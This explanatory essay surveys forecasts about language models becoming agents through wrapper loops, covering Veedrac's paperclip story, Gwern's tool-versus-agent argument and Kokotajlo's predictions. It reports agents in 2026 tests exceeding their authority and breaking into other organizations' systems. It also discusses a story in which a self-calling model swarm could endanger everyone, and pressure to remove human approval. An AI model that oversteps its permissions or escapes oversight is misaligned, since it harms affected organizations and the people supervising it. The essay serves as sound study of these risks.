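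In an exchange that appears in *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong user dkirmani attacked the idea of general optimality, arguing that whether a method is generally good depends on which cases matter. For example, no program can compress every book in a library of all possible texts. Veedrac answered that this is true but empty, because it concerns a world in which no observation is related to any other. Real text has regularities, so one predictor can be better than another across a very wide range of it. But dkirmani also doubted that we can infer anything about searching through possible designs from skill with the kinds of text found on the internet, and this doubt applies directly to the first premise.

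Other commenters asked whether highly optimized answers are dangerous. One gave the example of measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom, which might require dangerous equipment but produces a harmless number. Veedrac thought the number was safe because a measurement leaves little room for unusual solutions. If someone asked instead for the shortest program that would get the measurement made, the best answer might not be safe. The claim is therefore strongest for requests that leave the method open, such as the request for paperclips.

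### Whether anyone would run the code

The fourth premise fails in the story's real ending, and Veedrac admits that this counts in favour of systems that are not agents. An intelligent agent that wanted the user to run the script would not have made refusing so easy.

One commenter doubted that everyone would be as careful, and pointed to a hobby project that used GPT-3 to let people operate a computer in plain English. If such a thing exists, the commenter wrote, someone will run the code. Veedrac replied that GPT-3's code posed no existential risk, and wanted readers to conclude more than that they should avoid running code from neural networks. Text can affect the world in many ways, and Veedrac had chosen code as the example because it is quick, precise and easy to use.

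By 2025–2026, the first step of the story had become ordinary. Coding models write shell scripts, and many developers use them inside wrappers that run the commands. A script that splits a job into parts and calls a model on each is a normal request. The wrapper can tell the model which commands exist, so it doesn't have to invent one as the model in the story did. However, these models have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning that rewards working code, which helps to supply the first premise. They show that a model can write such a script, but are weak evidence that next-token prediction alone would lead it to offer one to someone who only wanted paperclips.

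### Agency and optimization power

One reader summarized the post as claiming that optimization power is the source of the danger and that agency is independent of it. Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. Another commenter thought the claim was clearly false under any reasonable definitions, and that the post read more like a story than an argument. This critic argued that people have to think while they carry out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine a system with one part that plans everything in advance and another that only carries out the plan.

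Veedrac answered that the story doesn't work that way, since the programs query the model for new actions as they run. Still, thinking of a good next action is different from carrying it out or wanting it done, and the first can to some extent occur without the others. For example, a person can give excellent advice on robbing a bank without intending to rob one.

But the story supports the critic on another point. Veedrac wanted an agent so crude that none of the system's power could come from the agent's cleverness. Yet the swarm progresses inefficiently until one branch adds a database and removes the duplicates. The model is no smarter afterwards, so the improvement must come from how the programs organize its calls. The way people build an agent around a predictor can therefore affect the whole system's capability, as well as whether it acts.

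### Blocking one method at a time

The commentary continues the story to show why forbidding particular methods might fail. If the user tells the model not to call itself, it suggests getting another model and asking that one for the code. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating machines that could kill everyone. If the user restricts it to improving existing technology, it improves computers so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI. The first continuation is realistic, but the others assume a model that can make enormous advances in engineering, which is hard to reconcile with one that can't think for longer than ten seconds at a time.

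A commenter objected that nobody should rely on a model's deficiencies to keep it safe, because a larger version would predictably be unsafe. Veedrac had never meant to present the model as safe, but suspected that people might have to accept a system that would be deadly only if it were all-powerful. If neural networks lead to general AI, Veedrac expected developers to have few formal guarantees about a model's goals but much more control over how it computes. Another commenter wondered whether OpenAI's raters might train models not to write code that calls itself, making them somewhat less useful.

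In a later comment that seems to refer to this story, Veedrac said it was about trying to make capable systems safe by blocking specific ways they solve problems, when the systems don't share their users' values. A system that did share those values would not choose such an answer. This is a good reason not to depend on a list of forbidden methods, but the story does not show that practical barriers are useless. Limited permissions would have kept one branch from shutting down the others, and the user avoided the disaster by reading the script before running it.

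## Forecasts that users and companies would build agents from predictors

In Veedrac's story, the language model suggests the program that turns it into an agent. Forecasters more often expected people to write such a program, because most customers would rather have a job done than read advice on how to do it. These forecasts depend on what customers want and how well a predictor works inside a short, ordinary program, and they don't require a hidden optimizer inside the network.

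### The wrapper loop

Suppose a user wants to free ten gigabytes of disk space without deleting any photographs. A wrapper could handle the job like this:

1. It writes a prompt that contains the goal, the commands available and an empty log.
2. It runs the model, which continues the text with a likely next command, such as one that lists the largest folders.
3. It copies the command out of the model's text and carries it out.
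4. It adds the command and the result to the log. The result might show 30 gigabytes of photographs, 14 of old videos and 6 of downloads.
5. It runs the model again on the longer text, and the likely next command is now one that opens the video folder.

The loop ends when the model writes an agreed word, such as "finished", or when the program reaches a limit on the number of calls. If g is the goal, aₜ is the command at step t and oₜ is its result, the software draws each command from

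p(aₜ | g, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The model still only predicts text, but its commands now affect its next input. For example, a command that deletes a folder changes the next directory listing.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the log serves as its memory. The log of a long job would soon exceed GPT-3's input limit of about 2,000 tokens. The wrapper can then have the model summarize the log, or save notes in a file and look them up later. But a summary can lose information. If it keeps "free ten gigabytes" but drops "without deleting photographs", the model will work towards a different goal from then on.

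The loop makes the system persistent because the program calls the model again after a failed command, whether or not the model itself tends to keep trying. If the log is saved on disk, the work can resume after the computer restarts.

In 2020, a blogger sketched a more ambitious wrapper, designed to produce paperclips. The software would prompt a language model for a list of possible actions, then for estimates of how many paperclips each sequence of actions would produce. A tree search, like the one in a chess program, would use these estimates to choose an action. The model would then break that action into smaller steps and translate them into shell commands or key presses. The blogger called this a thought experiment because GPT-3 did not model the world well enough and the plan depended on larger models doing so. The search runs in ordinary software, so the language model itself need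 not contain an optimizer.

### Gwern's economic argument

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates from 2016, before GPT-3, and he later extended it. Its economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a person's share of the original time is h, and the AI's part becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

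1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If an AI takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes one second to approve it, making the AI ten times as fast cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.1, which makes the process 1.8 times as fast. Even an AI that took no time would only double the speed.

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI gets faster. At the start, the person and the AI each take one second, so removing the person doubles the speed. Once the AI needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person cuts the time from 1.1 seconds to 0.1, making the process 11 times as fast. A firm might accept a somewhat less accurate system for that gain in speed.

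Gwern's examples are high-frequency trading and "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. He writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People who only approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to check them, and may then slow the system down without making it safer.

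He also argues that advice is only a substitute for what people want. A driver wants to reach the destination, and an investor wants to make a profit. He notes that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning.

The argument is strong where speed decides who wins and mistakes do little harm, but weaker where human review takes up little of the total time. If a lawyer spends an hour reviewing a contract that takes a month to negotiate, removing the lawyer saves almost no time. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

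### His argument about intelligence

Gwern's second argument is that agents will give better answers, because a system that can choose its data and computation learns more from the same effort. Suppose a laboratory knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point. If it tests the middle of the remaining range each time, ten tests narrow the answer to within one degree. If it picked temperatures at random, it would need about 2,000 tests to do as well on average.

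Gwern's closest parallel to a language model is the Go program AlphaGo. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in recorded human games, which brought it to professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in those games. Gwern adds that a model trained only on experts' behaviour may do badly in unusual situations, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no record of how to recover from them.

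These examples support the claim that choosing helps, but Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include the attention mechanism inside a network, the selection of training examples and the automatic tuning of a network's design. GPT-3 uses attention, so by this standard it was already partly an agent even though it only made predictions. A laboratory could let software choose which measurements to make and still leave every decision about the results to people. The argument therefore gives a good reason to expect more choosing inside AI systems, but a weaker one to expect systems that act in the world without human approval.

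Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so it can do everything a tool can do, and the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploring to be worthwhile.

Both assumptions can fail. If an agent can only learn whether a file matters by deleting it, it may lose something irreplaceable before it learns to leave files alone. The proof also compares the best possible systems, while developers have to use whatever training produces for a given budget. As Gwern recognizes, "at least as good" also allows a tie.

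### Forecasts that named language models

The most detailed forecast with specific dates came from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) forecast AI's development year by year from August 2021. Kokotajlo expected programmers to combine many model calls into what he called bureaucracies. For example, a user would say "Buy me a USB stick", and one set of prompts would pass the request to another that searched the web, compared prices and made the purchase.

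He did not expect wrapping alone to work well. In his account of 2024, one forward pass is like a snap judgment, and some systems have the model write notes to itself for the next pass. These systems are easily distracted, and their notes can turn into gibberish. Teams can get them to do impressive things, but for most tasks cannot make them perform acceptably every time. In the story, the breakthrough comes in 2025, when developers train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning, first on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. By 2026, the same method has produced assistants that do useful paid work.

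Kokotajlo went through the results in an interview, which Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, published in edited form:

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No substantially bigger models | 2024 | Companies did train some bigger models |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Happened in 2022, but only when opponents didn't know they were playing an AI |
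| Reinforcement learning produces capable agents | 2025 | Happened, but with problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead of games |
| Assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | Both Kokotajlo and Collier count this as correct |
| AI propaganda splits the internet into separate territories | 2024–2026 | Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong |

Kokotajlo's forecasts about agents did well, especially since he made them more than a year before ChatGPT, but this assessment is his own. The blog post *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced his next scenario, jokes that he "got it all right" and then lists several misses. Many other people made forecasts in 2021, and hardly anyone scores the ones that failed. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

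### How soon people connected GPT-3 to a computer

In a later forum comment, Gwern claimed that it took only a few weeks in June 2020 for someone to connect GPT-3 to a command line and try to make it autonomous. OpenAI (2020) had opened its API, which lets other programs send text to the model, on 11 June. About a month later, Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up of early projects, mentioned using the model to turn plain language into commands for Bash, a program that runs typed commands.

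A system that writes commands is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense if a person reads each command and decides whether to run it, and the result never goes back to the model. The round-up therefore supports the first part of Gwern's claim better than the part about autonomy. By April 2021, users of the forum MetaFilter were joking in the thread *~> how about a nice game of chess* (2021) about a command-line tool with an option called "live-dangerously". The name suggests that some developers were willing to remove a safeguard.

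Another early user came much closer to building an agent by giving GPT-3 control of the Chrome browser and the objective of buying a pair of AirPods. A full web page was too long for one prompt, so the software split it into pieces and had the model propose an action for each. It then prompted the model to pick the best proposal in rounds, as in a knockout tournament. The system reached the product page but then got sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy.

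OpenAI was also moving towards software that acts. In its announcement of Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained partly on source code, the company said the model could interpret simple commands in plain language and carry them out for the user. This is good evidence for Gwern's economic argument, because developers started adding actions while the models were still bad at them.

### Reasons to expect tools to last

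Some people expected tools to remain the normal form of AI. Karnofsky thought tool mode should be the default picture of a future general AI. Gwern's essay also cites a 2019 report in which the researcher Eric Drexler argues that tools for narrow domains will win economically despite the advantages of agents. A company that needs translations, for example, may have no use for a translation system that can also send emails.

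Boaz Barak, who compared a pretrained model to a forklift, said he was not arguing for the position that Gwern had attacked. He did not deny that people would build agents, or insist that humans must always stay in the loop. He and Gwern therefore disagreed little about whether people would build agents, and more about where an agent's abilities come from.

Another reason for doubt was that errors build up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95 and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing 20 steps is

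0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 99.9 percent per step, the chance of completing the whole task is 98 percent. A model that looks reliable on single steps can therefore fail most of the time as an agent.

The calculation assumes that the system never recovers from a mistake. Suppose it notices four out of five failed steps and gets one more try at each, with the same 95 percent chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises to 79 percent. A wrapper can often detect a faulty program easily, because the program produces an error message. A false promise in an email is harder to detect, and the email can't be retried once it has been sent. Compounding errors are therefore a stronger argument against agents in jobs where mistakes are hard to detect or undo. They are also a poor argument for the long term, since a small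 improvement per step has a large effect over many steps.

Liability gives companies a reason to have people check a model's actions even when the model is usually right. Suppose checking an action costs £2 and catches one mistake in every 1,000 actions. If a mistake costs £500, checking prevents an average loss of 50 pence per action, so a company saves money by stopping. If a mistake costs £50,000, checking prevents an average loss of £50 per action, so it is well worth doing. But a company that can leave the loss to its customers has little reason to keep checking.

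OpenAI showed this caution in its early rules, which required applications built on the API to pass a review before launch. It listed keeping a human in the loop among the constraints that could make applications safer. Its main concern was misuse, because open-ended applications could produce large amounts of harmful text. Such rules can slow the spread of agents, but the company that sets them also profits when customers find more uses for its models.

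### From failing wrappers to working agents

The first wrappers around chat models mostly failed at difficult tasks. *Giving ChatGPT access to a real terminal..?*, a post on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes a full loop in which error messages and other output went back to the model. ChatGPT made up the output of commands, mixed explanations into the commands themselves and rarely tried another plan after a failure. It also kept responding that it had no access to a computer. The post concludes that ChatGPT could not do complex tasks, but suggests that later versions might.

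Some of these failures follow directly from text prediction. In a recorded terminal session, each command is followed by its output, so a good predictor that writes a command will go on to write made-up output for it. A wrapper can prevent this by stopping the model at the end of each command and inserting the real output. ChatGPT's claim that it had no computer probably came from its later training as a chatbot, since a person typing into a terminal would be unlikely to say that.

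AutoGPT, a widely shared wrapper from 2023, also disappointed people who hoped it could work on its own. In a forum discussion from that period, one participant said that language models showed a surprising lack of agency that alignment theorists had not predicted. Gwern answered that people were already adding web browsing, code execution and plugins to the models, as he had expected. The first participant accepted that models would use such tools but saw no drive in them to change the world, because they "react to stimuli, then go silent again." Both descriptions can be right, since the model stops after each answer and the wrapper starts it again.

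By 2026, the view that agents would remain impractical had become hard to defend. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. A correction in March had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, too little to affect the overall trend.

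Compounding errors still matter at these horizons. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, a model with a horizon of T minutes completes a task of t minutes with probability 0.5^(t/T). A model with a 16-hour horizon would then reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Real risks are not this uniform, but the calculation shows how agents can do long jobs and still need checking. It also supports the forecast that people would stay involved where a single mistake is serious.

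Forecasts that companies would build agents have been more accurate than forecasts that tools would be enough, although many people still use language models only for answers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in tests had exceeded their authority and broken into other organizations' systems, which supports some of the worry behind Gwern's essay.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

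The success of today's agents only partly tests the forecasts of 2020–2022, because developers now do more than wrap a predictor. After training a model on next-token prediction, they train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that agents perform. Kokotajlo told Collier that the agents of 2025 came from custom training environments with problems in mathematics, coding and web research. There, the model attempts a problem, software checks the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

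This training can make each step more reliable and make the model better at noticing and repairing mistakes. It also rewards outputs for their consequences, unlike next-token training on fixed text. If a model exceeds its authority after such training, observers cannot tell from the incident alone whether the behaviour came from characters it learned to imitate, the goal in its prompt, or strategies that earned rewards.

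The agents of 2026 support some of these forecasts more than others. They support Gwern's argument that companies would add agency in whatever way worked, which he expected to include reinforcement learning. They also fit Kokotajlo's story, in which agents disappoint when built with prompts alone and improve with reinforcement learning. They are a much weaker test of the 2020 plan to put a tree search around a language model, because that plan relied on larger predictors and better software, with no reinforcement learning.

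A fairer test of wrapped predictors would use the same wrapper and tasks for a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. Each would need prompts that suit it, since a base model may continue a request with more requests instead of carrying it out. If the base model did nearly as well, most of the ability would come from prediction and the wrapper. If it failed after a few steps while the other version finished, reinforcement learning would have added something essential to completing the tasks.

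One analyst of language models argued that agents which get their agency from a wrapper are much safer than those which get it from further training, because people can read the plans and intermediate results in the wrapper's text. In the disk-space example, an inspector could find the goal in the prompt and see each command in the log. Finding a goal that reinforcement learning had put into the weights would require interpretability methods, which could not reliably do this in 2022.
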